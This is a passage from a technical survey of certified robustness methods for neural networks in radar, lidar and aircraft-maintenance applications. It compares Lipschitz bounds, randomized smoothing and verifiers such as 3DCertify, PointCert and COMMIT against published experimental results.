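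Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, also links random noise to worst-case changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of this kind. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, restate it as follows. If the network picks the winning class with probability p_A under the added noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B, the vote cannot change within the radius

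R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.05 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, R is 0.12. The network gives the same answer for 99% of noisy copies that lie about 1.58 away, but the guarantee against the worst direction covers less than a tenth of that distance.

Feeding the network fewer cells also reduces the total noise it receives. A unitary Fourier transform leaves the noise spread over all cells but concentrates an object's echo in a few. Keeping 390 of 1,000 cells reduces the typical noise length to 0.99, and keeping 100 reduces it to 0.5. The margin need not fall if the echo lies in the cells that are kept.

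### Recognizing movements

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde evaluated two convolutional networks using 1,752 public radar recordings, a quarter of which served as test data. The networks had to distinguish walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Each input was a 128-by-128 spectrogram with the real and imaginary parts as separate channels.

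The researchers disturbed the test data in two ways. They ran an attack algorithm for 20 iterations to find the most harmful change of at most 0.1 in each input value. Separately, they shifted each recording by up to 20 time steps of about 4 or 8 milliseconds each and kept the worst result. They also trained networks on attacked examples, on shifted examples and on both. The table gives accuracy on undisturbed, attacked and shifted data, in that order.

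| Input and training | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, standard | 86% / 0% / 76% | 89% / 0% / 77% |
| Spectrogram, attacked examples | 79% / 20% / 58% | 84% / 40% / 78% |
| Spectrogram, shifted examples | 91% / 4% / 84% | 78% / 0% / 70% |
| Spectrogram, both | 90% / 32% / 81% | 84% / 35% / 74% |
| Cadence-velocity diagram, standard | 88% / 58% / 85% | 85% / 27% / 86% |
| Cadence-velocity diagram, both | 87% / 81% / 83% | 88% / 81% / 86% |

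Under attack, the networks with standard training misclassified every input they had previously classified correctly, even though all the networks had been trained with added Gaussian noise as strong as the signal. Training with random noise therefore gave them no protection against changes in the worst direction.

Training on attacked examples recovered part of the accuracy lost under attack, but lowered accuracy on undisturbed data and made network A much worse on time shifts. Training on both kinds of example worked best for network A. The smaller network B lost accuracy when trained on shifted examples. Differences of two or three percentage points mean little with about 438 test recordings. As with the heartbeat networks, the accuracies under attack are only upper limits.

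An attacker may not need access to the target network. Changes computed for network B cut network A's accuracy from 86% to 39%, and changes computed for A cut B's accuracy from 89% to 41%.

A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 18 to cover every attack in this experiment, because a change of 0.1 in each of 32,768 values has that length. Time shifts are harder to cover. A reflector approaching a 24 GHz radar at 1 metre per second produces a Doppler shift of 160 Hz, so starting the recording 3 milliseconds later turns the phase by about half a cycle and reverses the sign of every sample. The Euclidean length of this change is about twice that of the signal. An empty room is only one signal length away, because its signal is zero once the stationary echoes are removed. Any certified radius that covered this harmless shift would therefore also guarantee that the network reports a person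 in an empty room.

Converting spectrograms to cadence-velocity diagrams can remove the problem. The conversion takes a Fourier transform of the spectrogram along its time axis and keeps only the magnitudes, which show how often each speed recurs. A time shift mainly changes the phases, so the diagram stays nearly the same. With unitary scaling, this step has Lipschitz constant 1, so it doesn't reduce the certified radius. On these diagrams, both networks reached 81% under attack after training on both kinds of example. Some of this gain may come from a difference in scale, since a change of 0.1 in a diagram need not correspond to a change of 0.1 in a spectrogram.

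The same experiments exposed an error that a small Lipschitz constant would not prevent. When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted a recording of someone picking up an object along the speed axis, both networks became highly confident that the person was walking. The networks had learned to recognize walking by its overall speed rather than by how the limbs move. Such a network could fail to recognize a person walking on a treadmill.

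### Shapes and vehicles in radar images

Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied synthetic-aperture images in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018). They simulated an aircraft circling 715 objects, each a cylinder, a cone, a domed cylinder or an hourglass. They generated 1,000 images of each object, from different positions and with different noise, and used the resulting 715,000 images to train and test a small convolutional network.

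They measured robustness with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the shortest change that alters the network's answer. They divided the length of this change by the length of the image and averaged the result.

| Training | Accuracy | Shortest change found, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 2.01% |
| Similar features for similar objects | 92.1% | 2.04% |
| Attacked signals | 87.1% | 2.13% |
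| Attacked signals and similar features | 88.9% | 2.24% |

The last method gave the highest robustness, but its gain of 0.23 percentage points is smaller than its uncertainty of 0.26. A valid certified radius cannot exceed the size of any input change that alters the classification, so certified radii for these networks could average at most about 2% of the image's norm.

These percentages apply to the processed image, and the change at the antenna could be far smaller. The network's input for a pixel of amplitude a is (20 log₁₀ a + 40)/50. Most inputs lie between −1 and 1, which corresponds to −90 to +10 decibels. Over that range, the formula's slope rises from 0.055 at the bright end to about 5,500 at the dark end, so the same small change in amplitude shifts the input about 100,000 times as much in the darkest pixels as in the brightest. The published formula has no floor, and adding one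 at −90 decibels would still leave a Lipschitz constant of about 5,500. Goodwin and colleagues avoided part of this problem during training by attacking the received signal before forming the image, but DeepFool altered the image itself.

Viewing angle also limits the certified radius. From behind, a cone's base looks much like a cylinder's, and similar images from different classes keep the radii small, as similar heartbeats from different classes do.

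With real images, it matters which changes an opponent can make. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 500 images from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ground vehicles. Their classifier identified 90% of the vehicles. An attack that added one simulated reflector to each vehicle reduced this to 59%, and adding three reduced it to 31%.

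Randomized smoothing did not help. Voting over 100 noisy copies of each image gave 28% accuracy against three reflectors when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002. Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy to 20% even on undisturbed images. Brignac and colleagues did not compute certified radii, but the formula above implies that they would be small. If all 100 copies agree, the vote shows with 99.9% confidence only that the winning class has a probability above 93%. At the lower noise level, this gives a radius of 0.003, which a change of 0.003 in a single pixel would reach.

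Brignac and colleagues' own defence uses a generative model to redraw the vehicle from other angles, then takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for the new images. With ten views, accuracy against three reflectors was 86%. The method has no certificate, and they leave attacks designed to defeat it to future work.

### A Lipschitz bound for complex-valued networks

The methods for training networks to a fixed Lipschitz bound mostly assume real weights. Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, extended the non-negative networks that Neacșu used for muscle signals to complex data. They call the result RCFF-Net. The derivation of its bound has four steps:

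1. A ReLU multiplies a change in its input by a number between 0 and 1. For a complex activation function, the multiplier is itself complex. For many common functions it is enough to consider multipliers on the circle with centre ½ and radius ½. The largest spectral norm of WₘΛₘ₋₁…Λ₁W₁, over all diagonal matrices Λ with entries on this circle, is a Lipschitz bound for the network.
2. A circle has infinitely many points, so a computer cannot check them all. But the largest norm lies between ‖Wₘ…W₁‖ and ‖|Wₘ|…|W₁|‖, where |W| replaces every weight with its magnitude.
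3. In RCFF-Net, each middle layer is a non-negative matrix W⁺ times a single phase rotation. The first layer can also rotate each input separately, and the last layer each output.
4. Rotations do not affect magnitudes, so the upper limit is ‖Wₘ⁺…W₁⁺‖. The middle rotations factor out of the product, and those at the two ends preserve length, so the lower limit has the same value. The bound is therefore exactly ‖Wₘ⁺…W₁⁺‖.

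Without step 3, the two limits can be far apart. They are 0 and 2 for the weights of the saturating sensor, relu(x) − relu(x − 1). RCFF-Net excludes this sensor, as do the real-valued non-negative networks.

Training enforces the bound with the same kind of projection after each gradient step as in the muscle-signal networks.

Neacșu and colleagues tested RCFF-Net on removing noise from music, not on radar data. They used 67 minutes of recordings for training and 5 for testing, and measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. With the best activation function, an unconstrained network reached 30.2 decibels on undisturbed input and 22.1 under attack. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 0.93 reached 29.0 on undisturbed input, about 1 decibel lower, and 28.7 under attack, more than 6 decibels higher.

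The restriction on phases would matter for radar, where separating several speeds requires a different set of phase rotations for each speed. The first layer of RCFF-Net applies the same rotation to a given input in every neuron, so it cannot learn a Fourier transform. A designer would have to put the transform in the preprocessing, where its Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Ghost targets and interference

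Receiver noise is small in every sample, but other disturbances are large and structured. A burst of amplitude 1 from another radar that hits 50 of 1,000 samples has Euclidean length √50 ≈ 7.1, about seven times the certified radius of 0.99. Interference also raises the noise level, which can hide weak echoes. Brühl and colleagues add that noise in the radar's own oscillator can mask a pedestrian and that multipath reflections can create false points and obscure real objects.

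A larger certified radius does not solve the problem of ghost targets. If a reflection off a wall produces the same echo as a real pedestrian, a radius that makes the network reject the ghost also makes it reject the pedestrian. Telling the two apart requires other information. For example, a point is much less likely to be false if a second radar detects something in the same area one cycle later.

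The detection threshold involves a similar choice. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but also more echoes from the road surface, and too many false obstacles would bring an automated car to a standstill. Most radars set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Brühl and colleagues recommend setting it according to the harm a missed object could cause, so a weak point in the car's path would count for more than one behind the car. They found little research on how radar could provide guarantees against errors.

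### The closest result to a radar certificate

A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no Lipschitz or quadratic-constraint certificate for a radar classifier on measured data. The closest result is Gao's analysis of radars that recognize human activity through walls. Gao multiplies the network's product bound J by the constant P of the preprocessing to get a Lipschitz constant for the path from signal to scores, then uses it to bound the average loss when the person, the viewing angle or the wall differs from those in training.

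With high probability, the loss in the new setting is at most the training loss plus several penalties. One penalty shrinks as the number of training recordings grows. Another is the lowest combined loss that any network of the chosen type could achieve in both settings. Changing the person, angle or wall adds a penalty equal to 4JP times a bound on how far that change moves the received signal.

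This result concerns correct answers, because the loss depends on the true activity. But it bounds only the average loss, so it does not give a certified radius for any single recording. The last penalty also depends on the true activities in the new setting, which an installer usually does not know.

The penalty for a new wall is likely to be very loose. For a 2 GHz radar, a wall that delays the echo by another 0.25 nanoseconds shifts the phase of the whole signal by half a cycle. Gao's range maps and spectrograms consist of squared magnitudes, which such a shift does not change. The penalty still includes the full change in the signal, multiplied by the preprocessing's worst-case constant, which is again the weakness of the product bound.

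## Lidar: certificates for point clouds and fused sensors

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives a point with three coordinates, and a scan collects these points into a point cloud. A Lipschitz certificate needs a distance between the received input and the undisturbed one. The Euclidean norm can serve as that distance for a heartbeat recording or a radar spectrogram, where every sample has a fixed position. But a point cloud has no natural order, and its size varies because fog removes points and other lidars' pulses add false ones.

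### Why the Euclidean norm fails

Suppose a computer stores the same point cloud as two lists, and in the second list two points 10 m apart have swapped places. The Euclidean distance between the lists is √2 × 10 ≈ 14.1 m, although the clouds are identical. If a point is missing from one list, the lists have different lengths and the distance is undefined.

The Euclidean norm is a poor measure of how much an object has changed, even when the number and order of the points stay fixed. If a lidar turns by 1° on a loose bracket, every point on an object 30 m away moves by 2 × 30 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.52 m. For 1,000 points, the norm of the change is √1000 × 0.52, or about 16.6 m. This is about 17 times the certified radius of a network with L = 1 and scores of 2.1 and 0.7, although the object is the same.

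As with the time-shifted radar recordings, a certified radius large enough for this harmless change would also cover a dangerous one. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 points come from a pedestrian standing 3 m in front of a wall. Moving those points back onto the wall erases the pedestrian, but this change has a length of only √30 × 3 = 16.4 m.

### Three distances between clouds

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions*, analyze three distances that ignore the order of the points and allow clouds of different sizes:

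- The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in either cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other.
- The earth mover's distance spreads one unit of mass evenly over each cloud and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- The matching distance pairs up the points so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each leftover point adds its own distance from the origin.

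The table applies them to clouds of 1,000 points.

| Change | Hausdorff | Earth mover's | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° turn, object at 30 m | at most 0.52 m | at most 0.52 m | at most 524 m |
| Pedestrian's 30 points moved back 3 m | 3 m | 0.09 m | 90 m |
| One false point added, 10 m from the sensor and 20 m from the object | 20 m | 0.02 m | 10 m |

Only the Hausdorff distance ranks the loss of the pedestrian above the turn. The earth mover's distance for the lost pedestrian is small because the pedestrian accounts for only 3% of the points. But the Hausdorff distance ignores how many points support an object, so a single false point can count for more than a missing person. Under the matching distance, if the sensor is at the origin, a false point 5 m ahead counts less than one 50 m ahead, although the nearer one is more likely to make a car brake.

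### A Lipschitz bound for networks that read sets

*PointNet* (2016) introduced a widely used design for point clouds. It applies the same small network to every point to compute its features. Max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature over all points, and a second network turns these maxima into scores. Reordering the points does not change the maxima.

Let the per-point network have Lipschitz constant L₁ and the second network L₂, and let h be the Hausdorff distance between two clouds.

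1. Every point in one cloud has a partner within h in the other, so the features of the two differ by at most L₁h.
2. Take the point with the largest value of some feature. Its partner's value is at most L₁h lower, so the maximum in the other cloud is at most L₁h lower too. The same holds in the other direction.
3. If there are d features, the list of maxima therefore changes by at most √d L₁h in Euclidean length, and the scores by at most √d L₁L₂h.

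LipSDP or the product bound can supply L₁ and L₂. *PointNet* pools 1,024 features, so the factor √d is 32, which makes the certified radius much smaller. With L₁ = L₂ = 1, scores of 2.1 and 0.7 give a certified radius of 0.99/32, or about 3 cm. The 1° turn moves the points by up to 52 cm.

Averaging the features instead of taking their maxima removes the factor. The bound is then L₁L₂ in the earth mover's distance, and the same scores give a radius of 0.99 m, which covers the turn. That radius also covers the loss of the pedestrian, a change of 0.09 m, so this certificate has the same flaw as the Euclidean one.

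For clouds of equal size, max pooling also has a bound of L₁L₂ in the matching distance. A radius of 0.99 m then limits the total movement of the points, or an average of about 1 mm each for 1,000 points. Some newer networks use attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the points. Nikolentzos and Skianis proved that attention pooling can lack a finite Lipschitz constant in any of the three distances.

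They tested their bounds on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. The bounds were tight for networks that use averaging and very loose for those that use max pooling. Adding one distant point to every test cloud lowered accuracy by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and by 2.0 with averaging. This agrees with the table, where a false point changes the Hausdorff distance a lot and the earth mover's distance very little.

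Max pooling also has an exact form of stability that needs no Lipschitz constant. The pooled features depend only on the critical points, those that attain a maximum. Removing any other point leaves the pooled features unchanged, as does adding a point whose features all stay below the current maxima. Checking an added point takes one pass through the per-point network. But the points of a real obstacle can also stay below the maxima, and the obstacle then has no effect on the output.

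### Certifying a range of angles

A rotation moves every point, but a single number, the angle, describes it. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, used this to build 3DCertify, the first verifier for point-cloud networks:

1. Replace each point's curved path by a straight line in the angle, plus a bound on the error.
2. Pass these linear bounds through the network by linear bound propagation.
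3. Check that the correct class has the highest score for every angle in the range.

For a point 30 m from the axis and a rotation range of ±1°, the straight-line approximation is off by at most about 5 mm, while the point moves by 52 cm. For wider ranges, 3DCertify splits the range into smaller intervals and verifies each one separately.

Using 64 points per object and splitting the rotation range into 2° pieces, Lorenz and colleagues certified 95.7% of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects for rotations of up to 60° either way about the vertical axis, compared with 54.3% using simple interval bounds. For rotations of up to 5° about all three axes at once, they certified 58.7%. Standard data preparation includes random rotation about the vertical axis, which probably improved the results for that axis.

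Larger clouds are harder to certify. For ±3° without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024, because the linear bounds on max pooling loosen as each maximum is taken over more points. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tightened these bounds further.

3DCertify can also certify against noise that moves every point independently. For shifts of about 1% of the object's size, it certified none of the objects with an ordinarily trained network. Training with interval bounds raised the certified share to 91.4%, but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%.

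These proofs apply to rotations of a complete model of the object, including its back. A lidar records only the surfaces that face it, so turning a real car hides some points and reveals others, a change the proofs do not cover.

### Certifying a number of altered points

An attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar can create false points or suppress real ones. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same when the number of affected points is limited, however far they move.

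PointCert assigns each point to one of 400 smaller clouds using a hash of its coordinates, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. A classifier labels each non-empty small cloud, and the most common label wins. An added or deleted point affects one small cloud, and an altered point affects at most two, the one it left and the one it joined. Each affected cloud can change one vote from the winning label to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by two.

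If "chair" has 300 votes and "table" 60, the gap is 240. The label therefore stays "chair" after up to 120 additions, 120 deletions or 60 alterations, provided the tie-breaking rule favours "chair". The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues also proved that no larger number can be guaranteed without such assumptions.

PointCert's evaluation used ModelNet40, with 10,000 points per object, and two versions of ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects. On ModelNet40, certified accuracy was 79% when an attacker could alter any 50 points. Two probabilistic methods, randomized smoothing and a vote over randomly chosen points called PointGuard, had a certified accuracy of zero at that level. PointCert's result required a classifier trained on the small clouds.

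Classifying one object took up to 0.51 seconds, which is slow for a lidar that scans ten times a second. Sparse objects are also a problem, because it is hard to infer much about a shape from a single point. A pedestrian with 30 points would occupy at most 30 of the 400 small clouds, mostly with one point each.

The certificate also only holds if the unaffected points keep exactly the same coordinates. A 1° turn changes all 10,000 points, and so does a millimetre of noise in each reading. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that randomizes nearly the whole cloud by firing pulses much faster than the lidar does.

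Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, tried to certify small movements of all points at once. Their method, FreqCert, groups points by a frequency analysis of the object's shape and takes a vote among the groups. They report certificates up to a Euclidean radius of 0.12 on ModelNet40, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. If all 1,024 points move equally, a radius of 0.12 allows each to move by only about 0.004, on objects that fit in a sphere of radius 1.

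FreqCert's certified accuracies are not guarantees, because the proof behind them is wrong. The argument is that small movements leave every point in its group, so no group's label changes. But the points inside the groups have still moved, and the classifier may respond to that. The formula for the radius does not depend on the classifier's sensitivity, so it would give the same radius for a classifier that changes its answer whenever a point moves by a millimetre. One step also relies on 2x + x² being less than x/2, which is false for every positive x.

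### Finding the object in the first place

A classifier labels an object that earlier software has cut out of the scan, while a detector has to find the objects itself and usually outputs a box and a confidence score for each. A certified label doesn't help if the detector misses the object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that hiding a real object is more dangerous than adding a false one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

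*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. It checks whether a detector keeps finding the car ahead as that car turns or its distance changes. The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which usually takes a majority vote over the classes predicted for many noisy copies of the input. A detector's confidence is a number rather than a class, so *COMMIT* takes the median instead.

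The noise makes the median provably stable for any detector. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the input changes by δ.

1. The noisy copies of the old and new inputs follow the same bell-shaped distribution, shifted by δ. The two distributions overlap.
2. If a share p of the old copies gives a confidence below some value, the share of new copies below it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the worst case, all inputs with low confidence lie on one side of a plane at right angles to δ.
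3. This share is at most one half if p = Φ(−‖δ‖/σ). The new median is therefore at least as high as that percentile of the old confidences.

If the perturbation δ has norm σ, the median output after the perturbation is at least the 16th percentile before it. Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz bound with constant 1/σ, once probabilities are converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. This doesn't require knowing the detector's weights.

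A camera and a lidar need different amounts of noise. With σₓ for the image and σₚ for the cloud, ‖δ‖/σ becomes

√(‖δₓ‖²/σₓ² + ‖δₚ‖²/σₚ²).

A large turn would still make this number far too big. A point 2 m from a car's axis moves about 1 m in a 30° turn, so 1,000 such points give a length of 33 m. In a 0.1° turn, the length is 0.11 m. COMMIT therefore divides the turn into steps of 0.1°, computes a lower limit for each step and keeps the lowest. It also bounds each coordinate of the predicted box from above and below, and uses these bounds to derive the smallest possible overlap with the true box.

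Huang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to create 62 scenarios for turns of up to 30° either way and 62 for distances between 10 and 15 m. The table gives the share of scenarios with a certificate. "Found" means the confidence stays at 0.8 or higher. "Located" means the predicted and true boxes share at least half of their combined volume.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn: found | Turn: located | Distance: found | Distance: located |
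|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

The 99.7% for MVX-Net must be an error. No whole number of scenarios out of 62 gives 99.7%, and a guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the 93.5% that the same smoothed detector achieved under attack.

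All five detectors found and located the car in every undisturbed test, so the low figures come from the turns, the distances and the added noise. Huang and colleagues' headline results under rotation, 100% for finding and 53.2% for locating, come from two different detectors. FocalsConv was certain to report a car, but a search over turns of up to 15° found a badly placed box in every scenario. For MVX-Net, the search found no badly placed box even at 30°, so its 0% for locating may reflect a loose bound. Fusion did not always help. For turns of up to 20°, the lidar-only detector SECOND had a location certificate in all 62 scenarios, compared with 69.4% for the fusion detector CLOCs.

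The location certificate comes closer to operational correctness than most because it compares the output with the true box. The simulator provides the true box, which is unknown on the road, so the certificate applies to the simulated scenarios and not to new scans. It also covers only a car that is present, so it does not limit false alarms.

The certificate also relies on sampling, which provides 95% confidence, and on the assumption that the sensor data change no more within a step than between its ends, which Huang and colleagues checked only by experiment. One rotation scenario takes 600,000 noisy runs, or more than eight hours at 20 runs a second. These runs happen before deployment, but in service the smoothed detector must still process several noisy copies of every frame.

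### A parking agent and lidar noise

A controller can use lidar readings directly, without a separate detector. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a network that parks a simulated Audi successfully in 96% of attempts. Its inputs are 61 lidar distances in one plane over five successive frames, plus some signals from the car. Its outputs control throttle, brake, steering and reverse.

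The researchers used Marabou, an open-source verifier based on exact search, to look for inputs that lead to dangerous outputs. They chose three situations with other cars close by and defined two dangerous actions for each, such as accelerating hard to the left with a car on that side. A Lipschitz bound cannot express a rule that forbids specific actions in specific situations.

Marabou ruled out all six actions for the undisturbed readings. But each check used a single recorded input, so running the network once would have given the same answer. For noise, Bellotti and colleagues drew 1,000 random disturbances per setting and checked each one. In one setting, 11% of the draws led to hard acceleration to the left. These results estimate how often noise causes a dangerous action. Proving that it never does would require giving Marabou a range of values for every lidar distance, which the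 researchers leave to future work.

With stronger noise, the car often stayed where it was. Bellotti and colleagues see this as a chance to hand control to the driver. But the strongest noise pushed many inputs outside the training range, so the standstill may be accidental, and a system should not rely on it.

### Coverage and cost

| Method | Permitted change | What stays fixed | Type of guarantee | Cost |
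|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound with max pooling | any, up to a Hausdorff radius | label of one object | deterministic | one run once L is known |
| 3DCertify | rotation or another set deformation | label of one object | deterministic | up to 65 ms for the linear bounds, plus the network analysis |
| PointCert | any change to a limited number of points | label of one object | deterministic | up to 0.51 s per object |
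| COMMIT | turn or distance of the car ahead | confidence or box overlap | 95% confidence, with one untested assumption in the proof | 600,000 runs per rotation scenario |
| Parking study | random lidar noise | absence of six dangerous actions | proof for each draw, statistics for the noise | 1,000 checks per setting |

No row in the table covers a car that turns while fog removes some of its points and noise moves the rest. The guarantees cannot simply be combined, because they apply to different networks.

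A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no Lipschitz certificate for a detector on measured lidar scans. One obstacle is that many detectors sort points into small boxes of space, so the network's input jumps when a point crosses the edge of a box. This jump rules out a finite Lipschitz constant, as a radar's detection threshold does. Another obstacle is the size of the input, which *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) cites as a challenge for verification tools in general.

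Recent work on lidar detectors is mostly experimental. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tested six detectors under increasingly strong disturbances. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used simulated extreme weather to improve a detector, raising its average precision for cars in corrupted scans by 3.3 points and cutting its running time by a fifth. *ATLAS* (2026) simulated attacks on recorded road scans and found that detectors with better scores on clean data coped better with removed points but were often easier to fool with false points. A single robustness score would not show this difference, which matters because a missed pedestrian and a phantom car call for different safety measures.

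## A bearing-life estimator examined with Europe's aviation regulator

The lidar certificates each cover one object or one simulated scenario, but approving equipment for an aircraft requires a claim about every input it can receive in service. In a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft systems, studied what formal methods can contribute to such a claim. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a given property. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, describes the test case, a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, for use in ground maintenance.

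### Estimating remaining life

A component's remaining useful life is how long it can run before it needs replacing. With a reliable estimate, an airline can replace a bearing when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

The network takes as input a window of condition indicators at successive time steps. A condition indicator is a number that tracks wear, such as vibration strength. The network has convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs and outputs a single number. This is regression, as with the Thales flight times, so a sensitivity bound limits how far the estimate can move.

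### Stability, monotonicity and if-then rules

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements of the estimator, which means that they constrain how it behaves without requiring its estimates to be right. Let x be a window from the test data and f(x) the estimated life. The requirements then have the following forms:

- **Stability:** if some chosen inputs change by at most a set percentage and the rest stay the same, the new estimate f(x′) satisfies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
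- **Monotonicity:** if the chosen inputs shift towards more wear, f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- **If-then rules:** if every input lies in a given range, the estimate lies between two given values.

Collins also turned the estimator into a public benchmark for the verification competition that α,β-CROWN won in 2026. The benchmark contains three networks of different sizes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the stability properties perturb between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity properties use shifts of 5% to 20%. A script picks the test points at random.

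Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wrote the properties as linear constraints and checked them with an existing general-purpose verifier. Their method has two steps:

1. Abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bound propagation, computes a range that contains every output the network can give for the permitted inputs. If the whole range satisfies the requirement, the property holds.
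2. If it doesn't, the network may still be fine, because the computed range is usually too wide. A simulation then runs the network on many permitted inputs in search of a violation.

A property remains undecided if the range is too wide and the simulation finds nothing.

Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirmed the approach is applicable. EASA concluded that formal methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

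### What a Lipschitz bound could have settled

A tight enough Lipschitz bound could have settled the stability requirement. Suppose a window has 400 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the estimated share of life remaining is 1 minus their average. Changing one reading moves the estimate by 1/400 of that change. If 16 readings change by 0.4 each, the estimate moves by at most 16 × 0.4 / 400 = 0.016.

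The global Lipschitz constant of this estimator is √400/400 = 0.05, and the change has a Euclidean length of √16 × 0.4 = 1.6. Their product, 0.08, is a bound five times too large, because it allows the change to be spread over all 400 readings. The partial constants that Gupta et al. computed for Thales avoid this overestimate. The constant for any 16 readings is √16/400 = 0.01, which gives the exact answer of 0.016. An engineer would not need to examine every group of 16, because the sum of the 16 largest single-input constants, multiplied by 0.4, is a valid bound for every group.

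Such a bound holds for every window, whereas the general verifier's proofs hold only around the test points. But if the bound exceeds the tolerance, it doesn't show whether the estimator can violate the tolerance, and it can't give the engineers an example of a violation to study.

A Lipschitz bound cannot establish monotonicity, because reversing the response leaves the bound unchanged. If the life estimate rises when it should fall, the bound only limits the rise to L times the shift in the inputs.

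For an if-then rule, an engineer can run the network at the centre of the input ranges and use the bound to calculate the furthest the output can move from there. In the example, if every reading varies by up to 0.1 in either direction, the estimate moves by at most 0.1, a tenth of the full life. This works for narrow ranges but becomes useless for wide ones. The if-then rules come closest to operational correctness because the permitted output range can come from what engineers know about bearings instead of from the network's own output.

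Checking a network against rules with an external standard can also reveal errors unrelated to sensitivity. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins used Marabou, the verifier from the parking study, to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but showed that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

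### From test points to the whole domain

The stability requirement is meant to hold for every window the estimator can receive. Kirov and colleagues replaced it with local properties, one for each test data point, because existing tools handle these efficiently. In a footnote, they leave to future work both the empirical evidence for this reduction and any analytical bound on the error it introduces.

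Each stability property in the benchmark lets at most 16 inputs vary and holds the others exactly fixed. If the window has more than 16 entries, the set of inputs each property covers has no volume, and a new window with a little noise in every reading falls outside all of the verified sets.

The local proofs support a statistical claim. If a property holds at all of n test points drawn independently from service conditions, then with 95% confidence it fails for at most about 3/n of the inputs in those conditions, or 0.3% for 1,000 points. But windows from the same bearing resemble each other, so the number of independent cases may be closer to the number of bearings than to the number of windows.

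The claim also covers only stability, which Cofer distinguishes from *generalization*. Stability concerns disturbances around the training points, while generalization concerns how the network responds to inputs between them. An estimator that is stable around every test point can still be badly wrong halfway between two of them.

### Airbus: stress in an aircraft part

In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied research prototypes of neural networks that replace a slow engineering simulation. The networks have two hidden layers of 165 neurons each and predict 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads on it. These predictions could let Airbus plan maintenance for each aircraft individually.

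The researchers let every load change by up to 5%. Predicted stresses of at most 10, in normalized units, are then allowed to change by up to 1, and larger ones by up to 5%. A test point passes only if all 81 stresses stay within these limits.

They first searched for violations with an attack algorithm, then used linear bound propagation to try to prove that the remaining points had none, and settled the undecided points with exact search. The table gives the results for 1,000 test points and two of the five networks, which differ in the number of passes through the training data.

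| Training | Violation found by attack | Proved by linear bounds | Proved by exact search | Total time | Exact search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| 500 passes | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

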